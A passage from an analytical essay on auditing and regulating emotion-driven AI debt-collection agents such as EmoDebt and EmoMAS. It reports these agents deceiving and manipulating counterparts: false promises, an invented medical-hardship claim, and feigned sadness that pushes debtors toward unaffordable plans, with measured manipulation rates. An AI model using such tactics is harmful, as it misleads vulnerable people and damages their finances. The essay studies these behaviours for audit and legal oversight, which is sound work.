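An audit of consumer debt collection would have to add personal traits to EmoDebt's 100 cases, which all describe commercial debts, such as equipment loans and mortgages on business premises. The cases include each debtor's sector, cash flow and reason for falling behind, but nothing about a person's age, health or command of English.

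The auditor also has to know which model receives the changed detail. In the debt prompts that Long and colleagues print for EmoMAS, both the collector and the debtor receive the reason for the overdue payment, but only the debtor receives the cash-flow description. A change in cash flow can therefore affect the collector only through what the debtor writes.

EmoDebt's labels don't depend on the debtor, so the auditor can give both members of a pair the same sequence of labels. Any consistent difference between their conversations must then come from the language models, not the matrix.

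The auditor should define the harms before the test begins. These harms might include a threat that the creditor never authorised, a false statement about the debt, further pressure after a debtor mentions a crisis, or a repayment plan that the debtor plainly can't afford. Any of these would count as a success under EmoDebt's measures if it led to a quick agreement.

Rare harms require many trials. If a tester runs 100 independent negotiations and sees no threats, the true rate could still be as high as

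1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%

with 95% confidence. A collector with that rate would threaten almost 300 of every 10,000 debtors. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 negotiations without a threat, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. Comparisons are also expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting that threats rise from 5% to 10% when one trait changes, a tester needs about 435 negotiations of each kind, or somewhat fewer if the two members of a pair tend to turn out alike. Running the same 100 cases again and again helps less than adding new ones, because repeated runs of one case resemble each other.

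### Manipulation in EmoMAS

Long and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether EmoMAS's rescue robot followed its emotion labels under pressure from survivors, whether its emotional tone matched its offers, and whether it used deceptive or coercive tactics. GPT-4o-mini played the survivor, and either GPT-4o-mini or the much smaller Qwen-1.5B played the robot. Each cell gives the figure for Qwen-1.5B first, then GPT-4o-mini.

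| Source of the emotion | Followed the label | Consistent | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | 87.3% / 95.6% | 53.5% / 64.7% | 69.5% / 61.5% |
| Q-learning table | 85.8% / 91.5% | 53.1% / 65.7% | 71.8% / 56.3% |
| Plausibility adviser | 86.7% / 94.6% | 83.5% / 90.2% | 53.6% / 42.4% |
| All three combined | 89.5% / 95.6% | 63.5% / 78.6% | 64.5% / 51.4% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the plausibility adviser had the lowest manipulation rate, at 42.4%, compared with 56.3% and 61.5% for the two reward-driven advisers. The robots followed their labels about equally well in every version, so differences in how well they followed them can't explain the gap, and an audit that checked only the labels would have passed every version.

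The language model mattered about as much as the adviser. Qwen-1.5B was more manipulative than GPT-4o-mini in every row, by 8 to 15.5 points. If a creditor moved an approved policy to a cheaper model, much of what the audit established might no longer hold.

The lower rate of dishonesty with the plausibility adviser might come from its calm instructions rather than from the emotions it chose. For anger, it told the robot to show "controlled frustration while remaining professional and solution-focused". Long and colleagues don't print the equivalent wording for the other two advisers. Giving all three advisers the same wording would test this explanation.

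The task may also have raised every manipulation rate. The robot's prompt gives it an estimated arrival time and tells it to reduce that time gradually to match the survivor's urgency. If the estimate was accurate, each shorter time the robot offered was a false promise, and Long and colleagues count "exaggerated promises" as a manipulative tactic. They also report no manipulation rate for a robot without emotion labels, so the results can't show whether emotional policies make manipulation more or less common.

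It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The printed formula divides the number of manipulative messages by the number of negotiations, which gives an average per negotiation. By that formula, 95.6% for following the label would mean that, on average, less than one message per negotiation followed it, which is implausible. The percentages are more likely shares of messages. If so, and if manipulative messages were spread evenly, nearly every ten-message conversation would contain at least one, even with the best adviser.

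Long and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these rates. If each of the 100 disaster cases counts as one independent observation, 42.4% and 56.3% differ by about two standard errors, and 42.4% and 61.5% by about 2.7. The ranking is probably real, at least as judged by GPT-5.

### How far to trust the judge

A language model can check thousands of messages for an audit, but its mistakes may depend on their tone. Suppose that 40% of messages were manipulative under both the payoff table and the plausibility adviser, and that GPT-5 caught all of them. If it also wrongly flagged 4% of the plausibility adviser's innocent messages and 36% of the payoff table's, the measured rates would be 42.4% for the plausibility adviser and 61.6% for the payoff table, almost exactly the published figures. A difference in false alarms that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part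 of the gap.

Comparing GPT-5's verdicts with those of several people on a few hundred messages from each adviser would show how large the problem is. Long and colleagues report no such comparison, and they don't print the judge's prompt. GPT-5 also wrote the disaster scenarios used to test the advisers it judged.

An auditor can identify some deception without exercising judgement, by comparing a message with the agent's private instructions. In one of the used-car negotiations that Long and colleagues print for *EvoEmo*, the buyer's target price was $2,700. The buyer offered $2,000, said that this was "literally all I have left" after medical bills, and then settled at $2,500. The printed prompt template does not mention medical bills.

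### Finding the cause of a behaviour

The *EvoEmo* experiments also show how easily an audit can blame the wrong component. Long and colleagues attribute the sellers' deceptive tactics to an optimization that changed only the buyers. In an appendix, they offer a fuller explanation: the reward supplied a motive, the language model had learned manipulative techniques from its training text, and a long conversation gave it opportunities to use them.

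An unoptimized seller would have all three. Its prompt told it to get the highest possible price and described a commission of 10% of the profit, so every $10 discount cost it $1. If this explanation were right, the sellers would have used the same tactics without EvoEmo.

The seller prompt is another possible cause. The main text states that sellers received no emotional instructions, but the printed prompt includes a line for a "primary emotional state". In one sale, the seller of a chandelier tells a buyer who is arranging a pickup time, "It will be a sad thing to see it go". The seller may have been imitating the buyer's earlier complaints about money, or someone may have filled in that line with "sad".

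To find what causes the false claims, an experimenter could keep the seller fixed and pair it with three buyers: one without emotion labels, one with an unevolved policy, and one with an evolved policy. If false claims are equally common in all three cases, the optimization didn't produce them. If they are more common against evolved buyers, the optimization had an indirect effect, through what those buyers wrote. The experimenter could also remove the commission and the emotion line from the seller's prompt, one at a time.

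*EvoEmo* uses 100 negotiations for each combination of models and buyer type. That is enough to reliably detect a rise in false claims from 5% to about 17%, but too few to reliably detect a doubling to 10%.

### What each level of access permits

An auditor can test only what the owner makes available.

| Access | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Conversations with the collector | How often it causes the harms defined in advance |
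| Logs that include the emotion labels | An estimate of the matrix, and whether messages follow their labels |
| The matrix, prompts and code | Exact label probabilities, the reward the program really uses, and some false statements |
| Permission to change parts and repeat the training | Which part causes a behaviour |

The third level matters for EmoDebt in particular, because the printed reward formula doesn't match its description.

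An auditor who has only the logs can count transitions and estimate the transition matrix. *ProbGuard* (2025) automates this for language-model agents. It builds a Markov chain from recorded behaviour and collects more records until the estimated probabilities are within a chosen margin of error of the true ones, at a chosen level of confidence. It then uses the chain to predict whether an agent is heading for an unsafe state.

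Estimating transition probabilities from logs is slow when an emotion is rare. An auditor needs about 1,225 draws from the neutral row, or about 875 four-turn negotiations, to estimate to within two percentage points the prior's 0.15 chance of moving from neutral to angry. Estimating the 0.20 chance of moving from disgust to angry with the same precision takes about 7,500 negotiations, because the collector is seldom in disgust. If the owner provides the matrix, the auditor can skip this estimation and use the logs to confirm that the collector used the matrix.

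### When an audit expires

An audit applies to one combination of matrix, language model, prompts and safeguards. The log should therefore record the version of each for every conversation, so that investigators can later tell whether a disputed message came from the system that passed the audit.

Long and colleagues plan to make EmoDebt learn continuously because a fixed policy may adapt poorly when debtors change their behaviour. An audit of the matrix would then quickly go out of date. If the collector updated its matrix with EmoDebt's present search method, a single step would have about a 9% chance of at least doubling the prior's 0.15 probability of moving from neutral to angry, ignoring any influence from rewards. EmoMAS is even harder to audit because it revises its advisers' weights and its lookup table during the conversation.

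A change that improves a network by one measure can also make it violate a requirement it used to meet. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small neural networks directly, instead of training the networks. The task included a safety requirement to keep fuel in reserve. In one of six runs, a round of corrections raised the network's agreement with the best actions to 98.4% but made it violate this requirement. The model checker detected the violation, which the agreement score did not reveal, and one more round of corrections fixed it.

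For EmoDebt, a program could repeat the label calculations after every update and reject any matrix that fails. It would be safer to put the limit in a shield, a safeguard outside the part that learns, which intervenes only when the agent's choice would break a rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to calculate the lowest probability, across all possible policies, that a system will meet a safety requirement within a given number of steps. A cap on anger gives this kind of guarantee. If a shield caps the probability of anger at 0.05 per draw, the chance of anger within five draws can't exceed 22.6%, whatever the collector learns.

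The auditor has to repeat tests of the messages whenever the language model or the prompts change, and from time to time if the matrix keeps learning. A new matrix may favour an emotion that the collector seldom used in earlier tests, which would make the messages the language model writes under that label more common.

### From simulated debtors to people

The label calculations also apply to human debtors, because EmoDebt's draws don't depend on who the debtor is. Only the length of the conversation could differ. If people take ten messages to reach a decision instead of six, the collector has more chances to draw an angry label.

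Rates of threats and false statements carry over less well from simulations to real debtors. The collector's language model responds to what the debtor writes, and simulated debtors follow instructions. In the EmoMAS experiments, Long and colleagues told the debtor to find a realistic payment schedule and answer in one or two sentences, and told simulated patients to reach an agreement soon. *EvoEmo* instructed both sides to "strongly consider accepting" once their prices were within $10 of each other. A real debtor might send a page of explanation, stop answering for a week, or ask whether the debt is genuine. An auditor could simulate these behaviors but would still have to guess how common they are.

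Simulation is least informative about the effects on the debtor. A language model playing a debtor can write that it is frightened, but its replies can't show whether a real person would skip meals to keep up with a payment plan. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested EmoMAS with human negotiators or in languages other than English. To learn how often a collector's messages distress people or push them into plans they can't keep, an auditor would have to follow real debtors for months after the conversation, starting with a small number and with staff who can step in.

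## What regulators require and where explanation is missing

Lenders already use AI to collect debts from consumers, but the published studies concern phone calls and scheduling, not learned emotional policies. Choi and colleagues suggest that their AI caller did worse than people partly because it was less able to extract promises that felt binding. In a randomized experiment in the Netherlands, an algorithm that chose which borrowers to call achieved higher repayment with fewer calls than human collection officers, according to an abstract by Yijun Zhou and Qingchen Wang reproduced by Boltz (2024) in *Law Review (Economics)*. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, an AEA RCT Registry entry for what appears to be the same trial, lists a sample of 7,839 borrowers and states that one team of people called both groups. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared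 AI with human communication in an experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Clajus and Stricker work for PAIR Finance, a collection company in Berlin.

Laws governing such systems require reasons for decisions, acceptable conduct and outcomes, records, and human control. Hardly any of them require a psychological explanation, although Long and colleagues worry that EmoDebt can't satisfy regulators without one. Most of the rules protect only individuals, whereas EmoDebt's test cases are commercial debts. The question is therefore what would happen if a firm used a similar agent on consumers.

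### Which parts of the EU AI Act apply

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of them. These are the dates that matter for a debt collector:

| Rule | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 |
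| Article 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explain individual decisions based on a high-risk system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 12 | High-risk systems must log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | Providers must give users of high-risk systems adequate instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

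It is doubtful that a debt-collection program counts as high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists evaluating a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define this as assessing someone's ability and willingness to pay for services or credit. Read literally, that covers a program that works out what a debtor can afford. But the Commission justifies the category by its effect on access to essential services such as loans, housing and electricity, and a debt-collection program deals with people who have already had the loan. The draft also excludes systems that monitor borrowers after a loan is granted, if they serve only the lender's internal prudential purposes. A program that bargains with borrowers does more than monitor them, but none of the draft's examples for this category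 mentions debt collection.

EmoDebt probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because it bargains over dates and doesn't score anyone. A collector would probably be high-risk if it also estimated how reliably the debtor pays and passed the estimate on for decisions about new loans. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't change this. Nor would splitting the scoring and the bargaining into separate modules, since the draft guidelines treat components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system. These classifications are provisional. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft had no formal timetable for adoption and that even the final guidelines won't be binding.

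Annex III also lists emotion recognition, but the Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. EmoMAS infers the debtor's emotion from typed messages, so it falls outside the definition. The same agent on the telephone could fall inside it. The European Commission gives the example of a call-centre system that judges whether customers are angry from their tone, pitch and volume. A telephone agent that analysed only a transcript of the call would presumably fall outside the definition, although it might draw the same conclusion about the same person. EmoDebt only displays emotions, which this category doesn't cover.

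Even a high-risk collector might avoid these duties for years. Under the amended Act, a system already in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, explains that this exemption also covers later copies of the same model. It is unclear whether relearning the transition matrix would count as a significant change. The method and software would be the same, but the collector might behave quite differently.

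### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 applies to every AI system, high-risk or not, and comes closest to addressing feigned emotion. It bans techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive, or that people can't consciously perceive, but only if they meet three conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

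A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way. Serious debt could be such a situation. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on both bans in February 2025, and ThePrint reported that they cover hidden design tricks that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments. A repayment plan could easily be such a commitment. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

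Under the ban, someone must show what the debtor would have done without the tactic, and a transition matrix contains no information about that. The firm doesn't have to explain why the tactic works.

Newer laws on emotional AI mostly concern products other than debt collectors' bots. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, regulates systems that keep up a human-like relationship with a user. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations, so it probably doesn't cover a debt collector's bot.

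### When a debtor can demand a reason

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people some right to an explanation. A person subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In one case, a mobile operator refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case (C-203/22), states that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

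EmoDebt's transition matrix is an algorithm of this sort, and a debtor who received its 49 numbers would learn nothing about how her data was used. The accurate explanation is much shorter: EmoDebt chose the emotion without using her data, so different data would not have changed the choice. The firm could therefore answer the Court's question about the emotion completely, but the answer would hardly help her.

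A firm using EmoMAS would have more to disclose, because the agent's choice depends partly on the emotion it attributes to the debtor. With a complete log, the firm could work out whether the agent would have chosen differently if it had classified her as neutral instead of fearful. She could then object that the classification was wrong, so EmoMAS would give her something more useful to contest even though it is harder to audit.

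It is also unclear whether these negotiations contain a "decision" in the GDPR's sense. The debtor agreed to the plan, and an emotion label is at most a step towards it. But in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Refusing lower instalments seems more likely to count as a decision than choosing a tone. If the collector's software rejects lower instalments without human review, the debtor has a good case for asking why.

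Firms sometimes refuse to explain a system because it is a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled out a blanket exception for trade secrets. The firm must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the affected person may see. A company that claimed its learned matrix as a trade secret would therefore have to show it to the authority or court, even if the debtor never saw it.

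Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but only for decisions based on high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so a person could hold the right in December 2026 with no applicable definition of the systems it covers. This gap may not matter for debt collection, since debt collection systems probably aren't high-risk.

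American law has a stricter duty to give reasons, but it doesn't extend to debt collection. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, told lenders that using a complicated algorithm doesn't excuse them from this duty. The Bureau withdrew much of its guidance in 2025, so that statement may carry less weight now. Regardless, the regulation that implements the Act excludes actions a lender takes on an account because it is in default. A lender therefore doesn't have to give reasons under the Act when it refuses easier terms to a borrower who has defaulted.

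### Rules about conduct and outcomes

US debt collection law focuses on what collectors do. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) and its implementing rule, Regulation F, prohibit harassment, deception and unfair methods. According to the FDIC's *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act*, a manual for bank examiners, the current version of Regulation F took effect on 30 November 2021. The eCFR's *Unfair or unconscionable means*, the government's online text as of July 2026, lists specific offences, such as threatening to seize property without the right to do so. The list isn't exhaustive, so a regulator could try to add feigned distress to it.

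These rules have large gaps. Regulation F (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2024) covers only personal, family and household debts. It applies mainly to companies that collect for others, and a lender that collects its own loans under its own name is generally exempt. Such a lender must still obey a separate federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The same EmoDebt conversation could break Regulation F if a collection agency ran it but not if the lender did.

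The ban on deception may help a debtor more than Article 5 would. American courts usually ask whether a statement would mislead an unsophisticated consumer about something that matters, so she wouldn't have to prove that it changed her decision. It is unsettled whether "I'm so sorry to see this" counts as deceptive when a program writes it. It might if she believed a person wrote it. If the program had identified itself as an AI, the firm could argue that she had no reason to take the sadness literally, although people may respond to a sad message even when they know software wrote it.

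Britain relies more on outcomes. The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority began to apply in July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms must monitor the results customers get, and their boards must review the evidence at least once a year. The guidance lists exploiting a customer's emotions to mislead them as an example of bad faith. Under the authority's consumer credit rules, firms must treat people in arrears with forbearance and must not press them for unreasonably large payments that would damage their finances.

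In its 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers, the authority asks firms to recognise people whose health, life events, low resilience or limited capability makes them more susceptible to harm. EmoDebt's emotional policy can't do this, so a firm would have to add a separate component to detect, for example, a message about a bereavement and pass the case to staff. That component would also need testing, since failing to flag a vulnerable customer could be worse than flagging someone who is resilient.

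The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, similarly requires lenders to show reasonable forbearance, where appropriate, before they start enforcement proceedings. Lenders must also take the consumer's circumstances into account. EmoDebt's reward for quick repayment works against such forbearance unless someone limits what the collector may demand.

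### Records and human control

Record-keeping is the easiest of the four demands to meet with an emotional policy. Regulation F requires collectors to keep evidence of compliance or noncompliance until three years after their last collection activity on a debt, which helps the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervise collectors and assess risks to consumers. Under the AI Act, firms that use high-risk systems will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for repayment plans. If a debtor agrees to a twelve-month plan and can't keep up the payments after the seventh month, the firm may already have deleted the log of the negotiation.

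Neither rule specifically requires a collector to record emotion labels. A firm could keep every message and still leave an investigator unable to tell whether the sadness came from the matrix or from the language model. Long and colleagues' own software shows that keeping more is practical. In the prompts they print for EmoMAS, the negotiation history includes the creditor's emotion in each round. A summary for updating the model lists the outcome, both sides' sequences of emotions and how well each emotion worked at different distances between the offers. An investigator could learn a good deal from that summary if it were stored with the conversation.

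Meaningful human control is harder to provide. The GDPR lets people request human intervention and contest certain automated decisions, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. A supervisor who watched EmoDebt draw "sad" would have no basis for approving or rejecting the label, since nobody knows how it will affect this debtor, but could easily compare a proposed instalment with the debtor's income. A firm that wanted useful oversight would have people review each plan before it becomes binding, with the authority to change it.

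### A complaint about feigned sadness

Suppose a debtor owes €1,800. She writes that she has €150 left each month after rent, food and other bills. The collector follows EmoDebt's learned matrix with the 0.964 entry, so it opens neutrally and then expresses sadness. Its second message begins, "It saddens me that your account has reached this stage," and asks for €300 a month for six months. She agrees, misses the third payment and complains that the collector faked sadness to push her into a plan she couldn't afford.

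The firm can settle part of this within minutes. The log records that the program drew "sad" and passed it to the language model, so the sadness was a deliberate feature of the system, not the debtor's misreading. According to the transcript, she disclosed her budget before the agent proposed the plan. The instalment was twice what she had available, and over six months the shortfall would be €900. She can show that the plan was unaffordable without a theory of emotion, and in Britain that might be enough to uphold the complaint.

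She might also say that the agent singled her out because she sounded desperate. The matrix and the code give the firm a real defence, because they show that the draw used no information about her. But the same evidence would also show that about 9,640 of every 10,000 debtors who received a second message would have received a sad one. If a regulator decided that feigned sadness was deceptive, the firm would have proved that it deceived nearly all of them.

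The debtor may still ask why the agent chose sadness for her, but with EmoDebt no such reason exists, so the firm can't disclose one. The firm can describe the search that produced the 0.964 entry and test whether that entry raises the agreement rate. It couldn't truthfully tell her that the agent was appealing to her sympathy, or that it wasn't.

An EmoMAS log could contain something closer to a reason for the agent's choice, and that reason could be more damaging. In one of their printed prompts, Long and colleagues ask which emotion is "most effective for debt collection negotiation" and how to respond to the debtor's current emotion. If the log recorded that the agent had classified the debtor as fearful and then picked sadness, she could argue that the agent had exploited her distress.

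The hardest part of her complaint to settle is the claim that the collector's sadness made her agree. Even perfect tests can't settle this for one person. The firm could recruit volunteers, give them invented debts and budgets, and randomly assign them to a sad or a neutral collector that makes identical offers. It might find that 60% accept an unaffordable plan from the sad collector and 45% from the neutral one. With about 170 people in each group, the firm would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

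Now take 100 people like her, all facing the sad collector, of whom 60 accept. If they had faced the neutral collector, 45 would have accepted and 55 refused. At least 60 − 45 = 15 of the 60 must therefore owe their acceptance to the sadness. But the number could be as high as 55, if everyone who would have refused the neutral collector gave in to the sad one, while 40 others reacted the opposite way and refused only the sad one. So the probability that sadness made the difference for someone who accepted is between

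15/60 = 25% and 55/60 = 92%

The usual civil standard of proof, more likely than not, falls within this range. If sadness never puts anyone off, the probability is exactly 25% and she would lose on this point. She could prove it from the trial alone only if the sad collector's acceptance rate were more than double the neutral one's. A tested psychological explanation could narrow the range by identifying whom sad messages persuade and whom they repel. This is the only part of the complaint where the missing explanation would clearly help, and it would help the debtor as much as the firm.

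A regulator can do more with the same trial than she can, because it doesn't need to know which individuals the sadness influenced. A rise of 15 percentage points in unaffordable plans would mean about 1,500 extra unaffordable plans per 10,000 comparable debtors, which is strong evidence that the practice causes harm.

### Reasons or validated outcomes

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that it can be a mistake to demand explanations from a system, even when lives depend on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible medical theories have also often supported useless or harmful treatments. London concluded that careful testing of a system's accuracy and reliability for a defined use matters most, and that insisting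 on explanations could deprive patients of better decisions.

Much of this applies to emotional policies. The sympathy explanation for EmoDebt is the sort of plausible theory London distrusts, and accepting it would leave a regulator no better informed. Outcome tests can also justify rejecting a policy that nobody understands. If 100 of 1,000 debtors defaulted on their plans after dealing with the emotional collector, compared with 60 of 1,000 after dealing with a neutral one, the firm ought to withdraw the policy even if nobody could explain the difference.

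The medical comparison fails because a drug trial measures whether patients get better, which both patient and doctor want, whereas a collector can improve on every one of EmoDebt's published measures by securing plans that debtors can't keep. London's argument supports opaque systems that have passed the right tests, but no emotional policy has yet passed a test that measured the debtor's welfare.

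Another objection is that average results don't resolve an individual's complaint. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need to know the rules institutions apply to them so that they can plan around those rules and challenge mistakes. Even if a firm showed that 98% of its plans are affordable, the debtor in the complaint would still be in the other 2%. The debtor needs to know what the firm assumed about her income and how to get that assumption corrected.

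That argument is strong for the terms of the plan but weak for the emotion. If the firm had recorded her spare income as €350, she could show that the figure was wrong and have the instalment reduced. But the emotion was drawn at random, without regard to her, so she has no comparable error to correct. Her complaint about the policy is that the firm shouldn't have used sadness, and that complaint would stand even if somebody explained the policy perfectly.

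Good outcomes wouldn't answer that objection either. If sad messages led people into affordable plans that they were later glad to have, some would still resent a program that invented a feeling to influence them. A collector that lies about a debt also breaks the FDCPA even if the debtor ends up better off. It makes sense to require reasons for terms and refusals, require outcome tests for the policy as a whole, and ban outright any tactics that society rejects regardless of results. Of these, only the outcome tests would be much easier with a psychological explanation, because it would help predict which untested groups the policy might harm.

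### Who answers for a tactic nobody chose

The debt collector's habit of turning sad after its first message came out of the search, and no engineer at Cambridge chose it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines create a moral problem in such cases, because it seems unfair to blame a machine's makers and operators if they can't predict or control what it learns, and there may be nobody else to blame.

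The argument is weak for a transition matrix. Learning ends before the collector contacts its first debtor, and the 0.964 is then in a table that anyone at the firm can read. The developers also chose to include "sad" among the seven labels and to reward fast agreement with no term for affordability. They may not have foreseen this tactic, but they set up a search for whatever emotional pressure worked. A firm that deploys the table has either read it and adopted the tactic or carelessly failed to read it.

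Matthias's worry applies more strongly to tactics that the language model supplies, such as an invented hardship or a false deadline. No table lists these tactics, and a particular one might appear once in a thousand conversations. Still, the firm can test for them before deployment and watch for them afterwards. The firm has less excuse each time a tactic appears in its records and it changes nothing. The hardest case is a collector that keeps learning from live conversations, because a tactic could arise and harm people between two reviews. The firm can limit that risk by freezing the policy, so it should also answer for choosing not to freeze it.

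The law mostly reaches the same result without settling the moral question. Article 5 of the AI Act covers both the company that supplies a system and the firm that uses it. It applies to techniques that have the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and the Act's recitals explain that neither company needs to have intended the harm. A court would have good reason to reject the defence, which a company might raise, that a technique no one designed can't be "purposefully" manipulative, because that reading would exempt the systems that are best at learning to manipulate on their own.

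In the United States, the FDCPA generally holds collectors liable without proof of intent. A collector can avoid liability by showing that a violation was an unintentional, good-faith error made despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. This defence might cover a collector whose language model misstated a balance despite regular checks. It fits a learned tactic poorly, because a model that switches to a sad tone in 96.4% of its second messages is working as configured.

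Contracts between the lender, the software supplier and the maker of the language model can determine which of them finally bears the cost, but they don't remove the lender's or collector's own legal duties to the debtor. She may find it harder to get money from the supplier. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and not for purely financial loss. If the plan left her with €900 of new debts, she would have to recover that from the lender or collector under national contract or consumer law.
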